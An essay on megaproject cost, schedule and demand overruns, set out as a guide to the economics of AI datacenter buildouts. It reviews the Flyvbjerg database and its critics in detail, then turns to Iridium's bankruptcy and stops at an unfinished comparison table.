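# Megaproject failure rates as a guide to the economics of frontier AI compute buildouts

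## Megaprojects and AI computing campuses: the terms of the comparison

A megaproject is a capital project that costs about $1 billion or more, such as a dam, high-speed railway, airport, offshore oil field or big government computer system. The datacenters that companies are now building for artificial intelligence (AI) also qualify. *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), by the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, estimates that a site that can draw one gigawatt of electric power costs about $41 billion. Most megaprojects cost more, take longer and attract less use than their planners forecast, and AI companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year based on forecasts of cost, time and use. If those forecasts are also too optimistic, investors will lose money, and the companies may come under pressure to release AI models quickly and spend less on making them safe.

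### How to measure a miss

The usual measures compare what happened with what the sponsors expected when they decided to build. Cost overrun is the amount by which the actual cost exceeds the estimate made at that time, adjusted for inflation and expressed as a percentage of the estimate. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) puts the construction overrun of the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France at 80 percent. Budgets tend to rise during planning, so a company that measures from its latest revised budget will report a smaller overrun than one that measures from the decision to build.

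Schedule overrun is the time a project takes beyond the plan, as a percentage of the planned time. A dam that was planned to take 10 years but takes 14.5 has an overrun of 45 percent, which is the average for dams in early results that Flyvbjerg reports from Oxford University. Demand shortfall is the amount by which actual use falls below the forecast at approval. If a railway is forecast to carry 100,000 passengers a day and carries 49,000, the shortfall is 51 percent, which is about average for railways. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases. Nine in ten megaprojects run over budget, so the base rate of cost overrun is 90 percent. This rate doesn't reflect the size of the overruns, so a project 2 percent over budget counts as much as the Sydney Opera House, which went 1,400 percent over.

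Errors in cost and demand forecasts compound. The Channel Tunnel cost 1.8 times its construction budget and earned half its forecast revenue, so each dollar of construction earned about 28 percent of what was planned. That figure excludes financing costs, which ran 140 percent over budget. The tunnel provides a fast, convenient service, but its private investors lost their money when its owner, Eurotunnel, became insolvent. AI datacenters could likewise be useful without ever repaying the people who financed them.

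### Why forecasts miss

Researchers usually give two explanations. The first is optimism bias, in which planners sincerely believe a forecast that is too rosy. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the economists who built on their work, found that people tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. Flyvbjerg argues that new technology makes this bias worse, because planners who think their project is unique see little reason to study how others went.

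Strategic misrepresentation occurs when promoters deliberately skew a forecast because an honest one might not win approval. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, described the practice in a 2013 newspaper column about a transit terminal some $300 million over budget. He wrote that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment", and that the idea is to dig a hole so big that somebody has to find the money to fill it.

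Competition for funds worsens both problems. Sponsors pick the proposals that look best on paper, which, other things being equal, are those with the most underestimated costs and the most overestimated benefits. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest". Honest errors can produce it too, if the proposal with the largest error wins approval.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an optimistic forecast is an honest mistake or a sales pitch. When Eurotunnel first offered its shares to the public, it told investors that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. An engineer who believed the plan could have written that, but so could a promoter who did not. The distinction matters because better data will help planners who are honestly mistaken but do little about those who deliberately mislead lenders.

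AI companies fit the second explanation less well than transport ministries do. A hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and datacenter operators, such as Amazon or Microsoft) that builds out of its own profits doesn't have to persuade a parliament. But a growing share of the money comes from outside lenders and investors, who do need persuading. Competition is another motive for building, and it has little to do with bad forecasting. Van Nieuwerburgh points to recent research on the AI investment race, in which competition for future profits produces exceptionally large investment under great uncertainty. A company in such a race may build on a forecast it doubts, because having too little computing power while a rival has plenty seems worse than having too much.

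The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that overoptimistic forecasts can be useful. He thought people underestimate their own ingenuity about as much as they underestimate difficulties, so ignorance of the true cost gets worthwhile projects started. Flyvbjerg answers that Hirschman studied only about 11 projects and privately admitted to stressing the unexpected successes. That answer is convincing for the average project, but it doesn't rule out unusual cases in which demand also exceeds the forecast, and AI's backers expect theirs to be such a case.

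### Forecasting from other people's mistakes

Reference class forecasting, a remedy that grew out of this research, corrects a new project's estimate using the errors in earlier plans rather than checking the new plan line by line for mistakes. The forecaster chooses a reference class, meaning a set of past projects similar enough to the new one, and works out the distribution of their errors, from the projects that came in under budget to those that went furthest over. The forecaster then raises the new estimate by an amount taken from that distribution. Adding the median error gives roughly an even chance of staying within the corrected budget, and a sponsor who can bear less risk must add more. The same procedure works for schedules and, with the sign reversed, for demand.

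Reference class forecasting can correct for past forecast errors without explaining them. The correction is the same whether planners were too hopeful, lied or had bad luck. But the method assumes that the new project will go wrong in about the same way as the old ones, and the argument over AI is about that assumption. A reference class limited to gigawatt AI campuses would contain very few finished projects, while a class of all projects over $1 billion would contain plenty but include many railways and dams, which have little in common with data centers.

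### What an AI campus consists of

An AI campus is a datacenter site where fast connections link very large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI, so that they can work on one job. The chips sit in cabinets called racks. A rack in a traditional datacenter drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a current AI rack can draw well over 100 and is increasingly cooled by liquid piped directly to the chips. Many older datacenters would need extensive rebuilding to house such racks.

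Van Nieuwerburgh uses a 200-megawatt campus as an example. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power, which leaves about 167 megawatts for computing. That is enough for some 1,170 racks of a recent Nvidia model, at 142 kilowatts each. Running continuously, the site would use as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households, so it needs its own substations and high-voltage connections.

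The campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building and its fittings, $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure, and $5.6 billion for computing equipment, which covers GPU racks, networking and storage. Multiplying by five gives the $41 billion for a gigawatt campus, with roughly $11 billion for buildings, $2 billion for power and $28 billion for equipment. About two-thirds of the money therefore goes on equipment that is delivered to the site rather than built there.

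This split limits the effect of a construction overrun. If the buildings and power connections go 50 percent over budget, which is not unusual for a megaproject, and the equipment comes in at its expected price, the cost of the whole campus rises by only about 16 percent. Delay could do more damage. In the draft circulated in March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh writes that access to electricity is the binding constraint in many places, and that getting grid capacity and permits can take several years. AI hardware also has a shorter economic life than aircraft and other equipment that lenders traditionally accept as collateral. Unlike a tunnel that opens two years late, chips that wait two years for a power line have lost a good part of their useful life.

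### The size of the buildout

Five hyperscalers (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet) together spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, over four times their 2020 total of about $97 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026. These company-wide totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The 2026 figure would, for the first time, exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses generate before paying for such investment. This is why the companies increasingly turn to leases, joint ventures and debt in separate legal entities.

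Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment in the United States from 2025 through 2032, with 183 gigawatts of new capacity complete by the end of that period and more still under construction. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that the underlying model also includes about 227 gigawatts that are never finished, more than two-fifths of the whole pipeline, so the projection already allows for considerable failure.

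Over the eight years, $10.3 trillion averages 3.63 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. The table compares this with earlier American investment booms. Its first column of figures comes from the March draft. In the second, the exact railroad and telecom figures come from EconoTimes, which took them from the later version, and the rounded ones come from Van Nieuwerburgh's interview on an October podcast, Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). A Chinese financial journalist, 许, published a translation of the interview in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

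| Investment boom | March 2026 draft, share of GDP per year | Later figures, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | not given | about 0.66% |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | about 0.5% |
| Highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | about 1.1% |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.10% (1996–2003) |
| AI, projected for 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.63% |

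AI ranks first in both versions, but the margins are uncertain. Within six months the figure for electrification fell by more than half, and AI's lead over the railroads grew from about 17 percent to about 62 percent. Part of that change arose because the March calculation applied one cost per megawatt to the whole period, while the later one raises the cost by 4 percent a year. Growth assumptions matter less. In the interview that 许 published, Van Nieuwerburgh said that even if AI lifted real economic growth to 4 percent a year, the average would fall only to about 3 percent of GDP. The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, puts the railroad boom of the 1870s at the equivalent of 2 to 3 percent of GDP, which is consistent with either draft.

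Van Nieuwerburgh also warned in the interview that the historical estimates do not all rest on the same basis, and that the railroad figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes the chips, which are a datacenter's closest equivalent to locomotives. The chips and the equipment around them make up two-thirds of the cost. Without them, and assuming the same split across the whole buildout, AI's share drops to between 1.1 and 1.2 percent of GDP a year, about half the railroad figure. The claim that AI is the largest boom therefore depends on counting equipment for AI and not for the railroads. Railroad investment also passed 4 percent of GDP in some single years. The full 3.63 percent is still the right figure for judging how much money the economy has to find, since that includes money for the chips. But it is a forecast, while the other figures in the table describe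 investment that took place.

### Three questions for the record

Evidence from past megaprojects is most direct on the question of whether AI datacenters will earn back their cost, because researchers have measured cost, time and use for many such projects. Applying evidence about a single campus to the whole buildout requires caution. Construction problems at different sites partly average out, since a late substation in Texas doesn't delay a campus in Ohio. But the campuses all serve the same market, so if customers want less AI than the forecasts assume, most campuses will be affected at the same time.

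Financial strain may also push frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to release them sooner than they otherwise would. Flyvbjerg describes a "debt trap" in which a late project earns nothing while unpaid interest adds to what it owes. The owner of a half-built dam can do little about this except finish the dam, but an AI developer that owes money for computing power could also start selling a model before testing is complete.

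The last question concerns safety spending, meaning the money, staff, computing time and delay that a developer accepts to reduce the risk of harm from its models. Overrun statistics don't cover this, so any answer has to be inferred from what companies do when money is short. Even the direction of the effect may depend on whether a project misses its schedule or its demand forecast. When campuses open late and computing power is scarce, safety tests compete with paying customers for the same chips. When demand falls short, the developer gives up little by running tests on idle chips, but it has less revenue to pay the people who run them.

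## How often megaprojects miss their targets, and how far the figures can be trusted

The largest record of how big projects turn out is a database that Flyvbjerg began in the 1990s with 258 transport projects. It now holds more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, ranging from Olympic Games to business software. The journalist Dan Gardner, who wrote the 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done* with Flyvbjerg, told the training company Mind Tools in an interview that a little under half of the projects came in on budget. About 8.5 percent came in on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent met both targets and delivered the promised benefits.

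These tests are strict, so a project that opens a month late counts among the 99.5 percent that miss at least one target, even if it is on budget and full of customers. Records of benefits are scarcer than records of cost, so the last figure probably rests on fewer projects than the first.

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) has comparable cost figures for 11,011 projects, of which 5,596, or 51 percent, ran over budget. Flyvbjerg's 2014 figure for megaprojects was nine in ten, and the difference comes mostly from the mix of projects. Almost half of the 11,011 are information technology (IT) projects, most of them small. Only about 41 percent of those ran over, according to Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild*, which summarizes another paper on the same data. That implies a rate of about 60 percent for everything else. The older figure of nine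 in ten matches the rate for the original 258 transport projects. A reasonable first guess for a large physical project is therefore between 60 and 90 percent, though the rate depends a good deal on the type of project, and 97 percent of nuclear plants ran over.

### Overruns by type of project

The table gives average cost overruns for nine of the 23 project types in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*. Each overrun is measured from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to build.

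| Project type | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |

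The 2023 book has the same averages for nuclear power, IT and solar power, and slightly higher ones for buildings (62 percent) and wind (13 percent). A review of the book, *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business, gives the buildings figure as the average for all projects, but in the newer paper that average works out at about 52 percent. The averages for the two worst types, nuclear waste storage (233 percent) and the Olympics (157 percent), are based on only 25 and 21 projects.

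*Beyond economies of scale*, a Boston University study, found a similar ranking among energy projects. It includes power plants as small as one megawatt, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). Laura Hurley, writing for the university, reports that the 662 projects, in 83 countries, cost an average of 40 percent more than expected and took almost two years longer than planned. More than 60 percent ran over budget. Nuclear plants exceeded their expected cost by an average of 102.5 percent, or $1.56 billion each, while solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or below the expected cost. Projects larger than 1,561 megawatts had a significantly higher risk of cost overruns.

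Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reported that an earlier study of energy projects had found a much higher average cost overrun of 66 percent. A review of overrun research, *Appendix A How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, lists what appears to be that study's sample. Of its 401 projects, 180 were nuclear reactors, which averaged 117 percent over budget, while the other 221 averaged about 25 percent. An average across types thus depends heavily on how many reactors the sample includes, so the newer study's lower figure doesn't show that builders improved. A forecaster should start from the figure for the relevant type of project. The same list includes 50 transmission projects with an average overrun of 8 percent, exactly as in Flyvbjerg's table, but the two datasets probably share some projects, so the match is weaker confirmation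 than agreement between independent samples would be.

### Why repeated projects do better

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute the low overruns for solar, wind, transmission and pipelines to modularity. A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on one another but only slightly on the parts of other units, so a problem in one module tends not to spread. A solar farm is built from cells grouped into panels and panels grouped into arrays. A crew that has installed one array has practiced for the next. Manufacturers also learn through repetition, and each doubling of total solar panel production has cut the cost of panels by about 20 percent.

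Nuclear plants lack nearly all of these advantages, as Flyvbjerg explains in the 2023 book, which Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes at length. Engineers design most plants for one site. The builders can't run a plant for a while and then change the design, and they earn nothing until the whole plant works. Long construction also leaves more time for an outside shock. Japan began building the Monju reactor in 1986, and a fire shut it down soon after construction finished in 1995. It was still not in full operation when the 2011 Fukushima disaster turned public opinion against nuclear power, and in 2016 the government decided to close it permanently.

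Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared 612 modular projects (solar, wind, transmission and pipelines) with 10,399 others. The modular projects averaged 12 percent over budget, and the rest averaged 54 percent. About 8 percent of the modular projects went more than 50 percent over budget, compared with 19 percent of the rest.

This test is weaker than the reasoning behind it. There is no accepted measure of how modular a project is. The researchers gave engineering reasons for calling those four types modular, but the four were also the best performers in their table, so as a group they were bound to beat the rest. IT projects make up more than half of the comparison group, and without them its average overrun falls from 54 percent to about 33. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects. They averaged 14 percent over in Flyvbjerg's data, but the *Appendix A* review lists another study in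 which 46 pipelines, all major oil and gas projects, averaged 69 percent over, apparently before adjusting for inflation. The evidence that modularity helps is mixed for pipelines but good for solar farms and transmission lines, which also did best in the larger Boston University sample.

### Fat tails

The average overrun is a poor guide for IT projects because hardly any of them land near it. In the 2023 book, IT projects overran by 73 percent on average, but 18 percent of them overran by more than 50 percent, and those projects went 447 percent over on average. They alone add about 80 percentage points to the overall average, so the other 82 percent of projects must have finished about 9 percent under budget on average. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average.

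The pattern is milder for reactors. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes* covers 128 pressurized-water reactors, which went 95 percent over on average, with a median of 47 percent. Oxford Global Projects, Flyvbjerg's consulting company, prepared the reference class for the commission, which advises the British government on infrastructure.

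*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) fits a Pareto distribution to the tail of cost overruns for each of 23 project types. In this distribution, the share of projects that cost more than x times their estimate is proportional to x^(−α), so a lower α means that this share falls more slowly as x rises. Percival gives an α of 0.92 for IT, which implies that of every 100 projects that cost at least four times their estimate, about 53 cost at least eight times. For the modular group, α is 2.63, and about 16 in 100 would reach eight times.

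IT was the only type with an α of 1 or less. At or below 1, the curve has no finite average. Real projects have finite costs, so any sample has an average, but that average doesn't settle down, because a larger sample is likely to contain a new outlier big enough to move it. The published average overrun has moved in this way, from 27 percent across 1,471 projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) to about 80 percent across 4,677 in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022).

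The fat tail is well supported, but the infinite average is less certain. The 2022 paper fitted a similar curve to projects that cost more than twice their estimate and got the equivalent of an α of 1.3, which gives a finite average and an infinite variance. Whether the average comes out finite depends on where the researcher decides the tail begins. Either way, a manager who sets aside the average past overrun as a reserve may still be far short.

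The 2022 paper also suggests that large IT projects overrun because their components depend on one another, so a fault in one can cause faults in others. Its computer simulation of these chain reactions produced substantial overruns. Solar farms avoid this problem because their modules are largely independent.

Most of these projects were much smaller than a megaproject. The median estimate in the 2022 sample was $0.7 million and the largest was $594 million. The worst overrun in percentage terms was on a small software customization job estimated at $1,500, which ended up costing $425,000. The average weights every project equally, so that one job adds about 6 percentage points to the average overrun for all 4,677. Many of the projects were business software, such as personnel and supply chain systems, so the IT row is a doubtful guide to an AI campus.

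### Does a missed forecast mean a bad project?

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, measured forecast errors and concluded that they seriously distort how governments allocate resources. Timo Välilä, an economist at the European Investment Bank, disputes that inference in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (2024). He accepts that the errors are large and systematic but argues that they can't show whether the projects were worth building.

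Välilä's first difficulty is that the database is closed, and the published papers give ratios of actual to forecast values without the underlying amounts. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, reports a similar complaint from another researcher and adds that claims from data nobody else can check "struggle to be considered secure". Flyvbjerg's side replies that any bias probably makes projects look better than they are, since organizations that keep careful records and share them tend to be better managed. This is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. For the 2022 IT paper, only 29 of the 367 firms approached supplied data, and the sample leaves out canceled projects. However, about half of the sample came from American government agencies through freedom of information requests, so it doesn't depend entirely on volunteers.

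The next difficulty is how the database measures benefits. It records use in the first year of operation, such as the number of passengers, and compares that with the forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester treat the result as the error in the project's benefits over its whole life. Dividing it by the error in cost gives the error in the benefit-cost ratio, which is the value of a project's benefits divided by its cost:

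actual ratio ÷ forecast ratio = (actual use ÷ forecast use) ÷ (actual cost ÷ forecast cost)

In a sample of 1,603 projects, first-year use averaged 0.83 times the forecast and construction cost averaged 1.43 times the forecast, so the typical project achieved about 58 percent of its forecast benefit-cost ratio. Välilä points out that this calculation is right only if use stays at its first-year level (or grows just fast enough to offset discounting) and running costs equal any wider benefits to the economy. On the first condition, Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that projects with a weak first year usually stay weak, and that the growth planners promise often fails to arrive. First-year data can't show whether this is true of most projects.

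Even a perfect measure of forecast error would not show how large a project's benefits were, or whether they exceeded its costs. Suppose two projects each achieve 58 percent of their forecast benefit-cost ratio. If planners expected $5 of benefits per dollar of cost from the first, it still returns $2.90. If they expected $1.50 from the second, it returns 87 cents and loses value.

Välilä ran a simulation to see whether errors of this size rule out worthwhile projects. It used the average errors above and assumed a 25-year life with constant use. Each of the 1,000 runs drew a random discount rate (the annual rate at which future benefits lose value compared with present ones) between 4 and 10 percent. Each run also drew a random forecast of the first-year benefit, between 10 and 50 percent of the forecast construction cost.

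Suppose a project is forecast to cost 100 and yield benefits of 10 a year, but actually costs 143 and yields 8.3. At a discount rate of 4 percent, 25 years of those benefits are worth about 130 today, so the project loses value. If the forecast benefit were 20 a year, with the same percentage shortfall, the benefits would be worth about 260 and the project would clearly be worthwhile. Of the 1,000 draws, 87.5 percent had a positive net value. The share was 51 percent for bus rapid transit, the worst type, where first-year use was only 42 percent of the forecast, but the averages for that type come from just six projects.

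The 87.5 percent is a product of the simulation's assumptions, not an estimate of how many real projects pay off. It depends on the assumed range of benefits, and Välilä concedes that long-lived infrastructure may well have first-year benefits below 10 percent of its cost. If the range were 5 to 25 percent, only about half of the draws for the average project would be positive. Every draw also applies the same average overrun, so no simulated project has an extreme one, and Välilä leaves out running costs. But the simulation does support the narrower claim that most projects can be worth their cost even when forecast errors are large.

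Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion. Chapman used public data on all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. Of the 131 with figures for benefits, 67 percent fell short of their forecast benefit-cost ratio, but 93 percent had benefits at least equal to their costs. The median ratio was 4.3 in the forecasts and 2.9 in the later evaluations. The agency carried out these evaluations itself, one or five years after opening, so they still include a forecast of benefits in the remaining years. But they are a much better guide to whether the roads were worth their cost than first-year traffic alone.

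### The baseline and the "iron law"

The Sydney Opera House's cost overrun varies by hundreds of percentage points depending on which estimate is the starting point. The *Appendix A* review gives an original estimate of 7.2 million Australian dollars, a revised estimate of 9.76 million when construction began, and a final cost of 103 million. The overrun is about 1,330 percent from the first estimate and 955 percent from the second. Adjusting for inflation can matter as much. The review also lists 11 Swedish hydroelectric projects that went 82.5 percent over before the adjustment and 21.6 percent over after it.

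Some project managers object to any comparison with the original budget. They say that designs change, so the owner ends up with a different and often better building than the one in the estimate. Flyvbjerg and Bester, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, reply that planners know that designs change, ground conditions surprise builders and prices move, yet keep underestimating these things. Flyvbjerg and colleagues add that the final investment decision is the right baseline because comparing against it shows whether the people who approved the project were well informed. Starting from the winning contractor's bid would add another bias, since contractors bid low to get the work, and starting from an early feasibility study would make the overruns larger. This argument is convincing for an investor deciding whether to fund a project, but someone judging a contractor's performance would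 reasonably start from the contract price and exclude changes that the owner asked for.

Chapman uses the same baseline as Flyvbjerg but disputes Flyvbjerg's "iron law of megaprojects", that they run "over budget, over time, under benefits, over and over again". The median English road scheme went 2.4 percent over budget and the average one 10.4 percent, and Chapman suggests that researchers who want to stress poor performance will choose the average. A study of 620 Norwegian road projects shows a similar gap, with a median of about 2 percent and an average of about 8. The English median also improved, from 11 percent over budget for schemes finished in 2001–2008 to 6 percent under for those finished in 2009–2016, whereas Flyvbjerg has maintained that overruns haven't improved in 70 years. Chapman thinks the most likely explanation for the improvement is better estimating and management.

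None of these roads was a megaproject, since the most expensive cost £489 million, and roads do fairly well in Flyvbjerg's table. Chapman's figures are good evidence against a law that covers all infrastructure and the idea that forecasters never learn. They are weaker evidence about projects over $1 billion, although 10 of the 11 schemes with a forecast cost of at least £150 million cost less than forecast.

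The word "law" also obscures the differences between types of project. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) interprets Flyvbjerg as saying that a particular megaproject's characteristics are "rather irrelevant", because optimism and deliberate underestimation explain the overruns. That view is hard to reconcile with average cost overruns of 1 percent for solar farms and 120 percent for nuclear plants. Flyvbjerg's later work on modularity accepts that a project's design has a large effect.

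### From past errors to a new forecast

The figures are best suited to correcting a cost estimate. The sponsor of a $1 billion railway could add the average rail overrun of 39 percent and budget $1.39 billion, but should also plan for an overrun above 50 percent, which occurred in 27 percent of past rail projects. For a pressurized-water reactor, correcting by the median overrun would add 47 percent. For project types with fat-tailed overruns, such as IT, the average is unstable, so the sponsor should choose an acceptable risk of running out of money and use the distribution of past overruns to set the reserve.

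The finding that 99.5 percent of projects miss at least one target doesn't mean that 99.5 percent were mistakes, as the English roads show. A benefit-cost ratio above 1 also doesn't mean that investors made money, because much of a road's benefit is time saved by drivers, who may pay nothing for it. Measuring how often investors recover their money requires following the companies that raised it, including those that went bankrupt and sold their assets.

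## Satellite constellations: from Iridium's bankruptcy to Starlink

Iridium, a satellite telephone network, opened in November 1998 and went bankrupt nine months later. The satellites worked roughly as the engineers had predicted, but too few people subscribed. The original investors got back less than 1 percent of their money, according to *Case study*, a summary by NCSES, a statistics center of the US National Science Foundation. The case is relevant to AI because Iridium had to pay for nearly all of its capacity before it could learn how much customers would use.

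### A network designed seven years before its first customer

The electronics company Motorola conceived Iridium, and in December 1990 it asked the American telecommunications regulator for permission to build it. Motorola's *Iridium System Application* (1990) describes 77 small satellites in low orbit that would connect portable phones anywhere on earth. Motorola wrote that it had to finalize parts of the satellite design by the third quarter of 1991 to open by 1997. Its engineers cut the number to 66 in 1992 and strengthened the signal. The first satellites went up in May 1997, and most were in orbit a year later.

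Iridium needed most of its satellites in orbit before it could provide continuous service even in a single country, so it couldn't start with a few and add more as customers arrived. Each satellite circles the earth in about 100 minutes and soon moves out of a caller's range, and another has to take over the call. NYU Stern's business school case *Iridium* (2002) puts the cost of setting up the system at an estimated $5 billion.

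Motorola intended Iridium to serve thinly populated areas, developing countries without telephone service, and small towns without cellular networks, where it wouldn't compete with ordinary cellular phones. During the seven years of design and construction, cellular companies reached many of these places, and few people in the rest could afford Iridium. Its phone cost about $3,000 and was unreliable indoors. Motorola had forecast $50 a month plus $3 a minute, but when service opened, American customers paid $70 a month plus $4 to $8 a minute.

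NCSES faults Iridium's leaders for failing to reconsider their customer targets as cellular coverage grew, but the bankruptcy court's findings are more favorable to them. After the bankruptcy, a committee of creditors sued Motorola to recover about $3.7 billion that Iridium had paid it, arguing that Iridium had been insolvent for years because its service never suited the business travelers it was meant for. The bankruptcy judge, Peck (2007), found in *In re Iridium Operating, LLC* that Iridium had commissioned six new market studies in 1996 and 1997, added a cellular roaming service and repeatedly revised its business plan. The banks' consultants, Coopers & Lybrand, put 20 to 60 people on the project and prepared a more cautious forecast than Iridium's, but both were far too high. Iridium could not, however, change the size of the network, which Motorola had settled in 1992.

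Judge Peck ruled that the creditors hadn't proved Iridium was insolvent. Banks had offered 1.7 times the amount Iridium sought in a 1997 loan, and investors bought another $242 million of shares in January 1999, when anyone could try the phone. Peck thought these investors understood the technical limits but misjudged how many people would subscribe. He listed cellular competition, price, software faults and weak marketing among the likely causes of the failure, but found no single explanation. A careful forecast can still turn out wrong, so Iridium's failure doesn't by itself show that its forecast was careless. An oversubscribed loan is weak evidence that the borrower's demand forecast is right.

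### How large was the shortfall?

The size of Iridium's subscriber shortfall depends on which forecast is used. Motorola's 1990 application projected six million subscribers, more than half of them using location, paging and messaging services. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Iridium's house of cards* reports that Motorola originally promised close to five million users by the end of the 1990s. Later projections were much lower. A table in *Assignment Iridium*, a student paper by Group E, EMBA 141, shows 600,000 voice subscribers at the end of 1999, rising to 7.15 million in 2007.

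Iridium had 55,000 subscribers by the summer of 1999, according to NYU Stern. That is 99 percent below the five million and 91 percent below the 600,000, although Iridium would have had a few more months to reach either figure. The W. P. Carey article gives only about 20,000 subscribers, without a clear date. On any of these figures, the shortfall is far worse than the 51 percent typical of railways.

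### Did the lenders hurry the launch?

Iridium's loans had covenants, conditions that put a borrower in default if it misses them. Some required minimum numbers of subscribers. The dates in the loan documents rule out the simplest version of a popular account of the failure, that these requirements pushed Iridium into starting service before it had enough phones or trained salespeople.

The subscriber targets that Iridium missed belonged to an $800 million loan. Iridium's *Senior Secured Credit Agreement* (1998) is dated December 23, seven weeks after the service opened on November 1, so its targets can't have set the opening date. Iridium's *Risk Factors* (1999), which the company filed with its annual report, lists them:

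| Deadline in 1999 | Satellite phone subscribers required | Total subscribers required | Cumulative cash revenue required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | 27,000 | 52,000 | $4 million | About 10,300 subscribers in total |
| June 30 | 88,000 | 213,000 | $50 million | About 55,000 by the summer |
| September 30 | 173,000 | 454,000 | $220 million | Bankrupt since August |

The figure for March comes from the student paper, and The Motley Fool's *Daily Trouble* confirms it with "a little over 10,000".

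An earlier loan is a more likely explanation. Under Iridium's *Credit Agreement* (1997), the banks' commitment to lend up to $1 billion would end on September 30, 1998, unless they extended it. Iridium had planned to start service one week before that, on September 23. The interest margin would also rise by half a percentage point on October 1 and twice more by the following April. When Iridium postponed the start of service to November 1, the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's warned in a statement carried by SpaceDaily (1998) that any further delay could affect milestones in this loan.

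The higher margin would have added little to Iridium's costs. Iridium had drawn $410 million of this loan by the time it refinanced in December, so each half-point step would have cost about $2 million a year. RCR Wireless (1999) reported a net loss of $440 million for the fourth quarter of 1998 alone. Losing access to the loan would have been far more serious. Iridium was also about to ask banks for another $1.55 billion, and its bankers' information document for those loans is dated November 6, five days after the opening. It therefore had good reason to show the banks a working service.

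The agreement also defined commercial activation so loosely that Iridium could meet the definition with hardly any phones in the shops. Iridium had to make service generally available, complete trials with at least five gateways (the ground stations linking satellites to ordinary telephone networks) and finish the first production runs of phones and pagers.

Testimony in the court case suggests that Iridium opened when it did because its chief executive, Edward Staiano, insisted on it, not because a contract required it. Leo Mondale, who had led Iridium's marketing, wanted more time to remove software faults, but Staiano, who had experience of starting cellular networks, refused any further delay. Peck's account of their dispute mentions no loan deadline. The evidence therefore supports financial pressure as one likely reason for the timing, but it doesn't show that a covenant forced Iridium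 to open.

Iridium was not ready. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 1998, says that the Japanese manufacturer Kyocera couldn't ship significant numbers of phones until early March 1999. The report also blames a shortage of trained and motivated salespeople. Most of the salespeople worked for cellular companies, and few of those companies' customers ever traveled beyond cellular coverage. But Motorola had produced about 40,700 phones by March 1, enough to meet the March target for satellite subscribers. Getting them through customs and into shops took time, but a shortage of phones alone can't explain a total of 10,300 subscribers.

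After the opening, the covenants did limit how long Iridium had to fix these problems. The banks postponed the March test to May 31 and then granted further extensions. When the last extension expired on August 11, Iridium defaulted on its $800 million loan and on a $750 million loan guaranteed by Motorola, according to RCR Wireless' *Iridium Charts Bankruptcy Plan*. It entered bankruptcy two days later.

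Iridium would probably have failed even if its banks had been more patient. According to CNN Money's *Iridium closer to brink* (1999), it also owed bondholders a $90 million interest payment on August 15. That was about $1,600 for each of its 55,000 subscribers.

Commercial service ended in March 2000. That November the bankruptcy court approved the sale of the assets to a new company, Iridium Satellite, which paid $25 million, or half a cent for each dollar spent on the original system. The new owner took on none of the old debt and had a two-year contract with the US government worth $72 million. The successor company's *2010 Annual Report* describes steady growth and a $1.8 billion loan to pay for replacement satellites. By then the original satellites had given their second owner about ten years of use. A buyer of a bankrupt AI campus could not expect ten years of use from its chips,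 although the building and the power connection would last.

### The rest of the class

Four other companies planned large satellite networks far below geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. The table compares them with Iridium, using approximate amounts.

| System | Satellites | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
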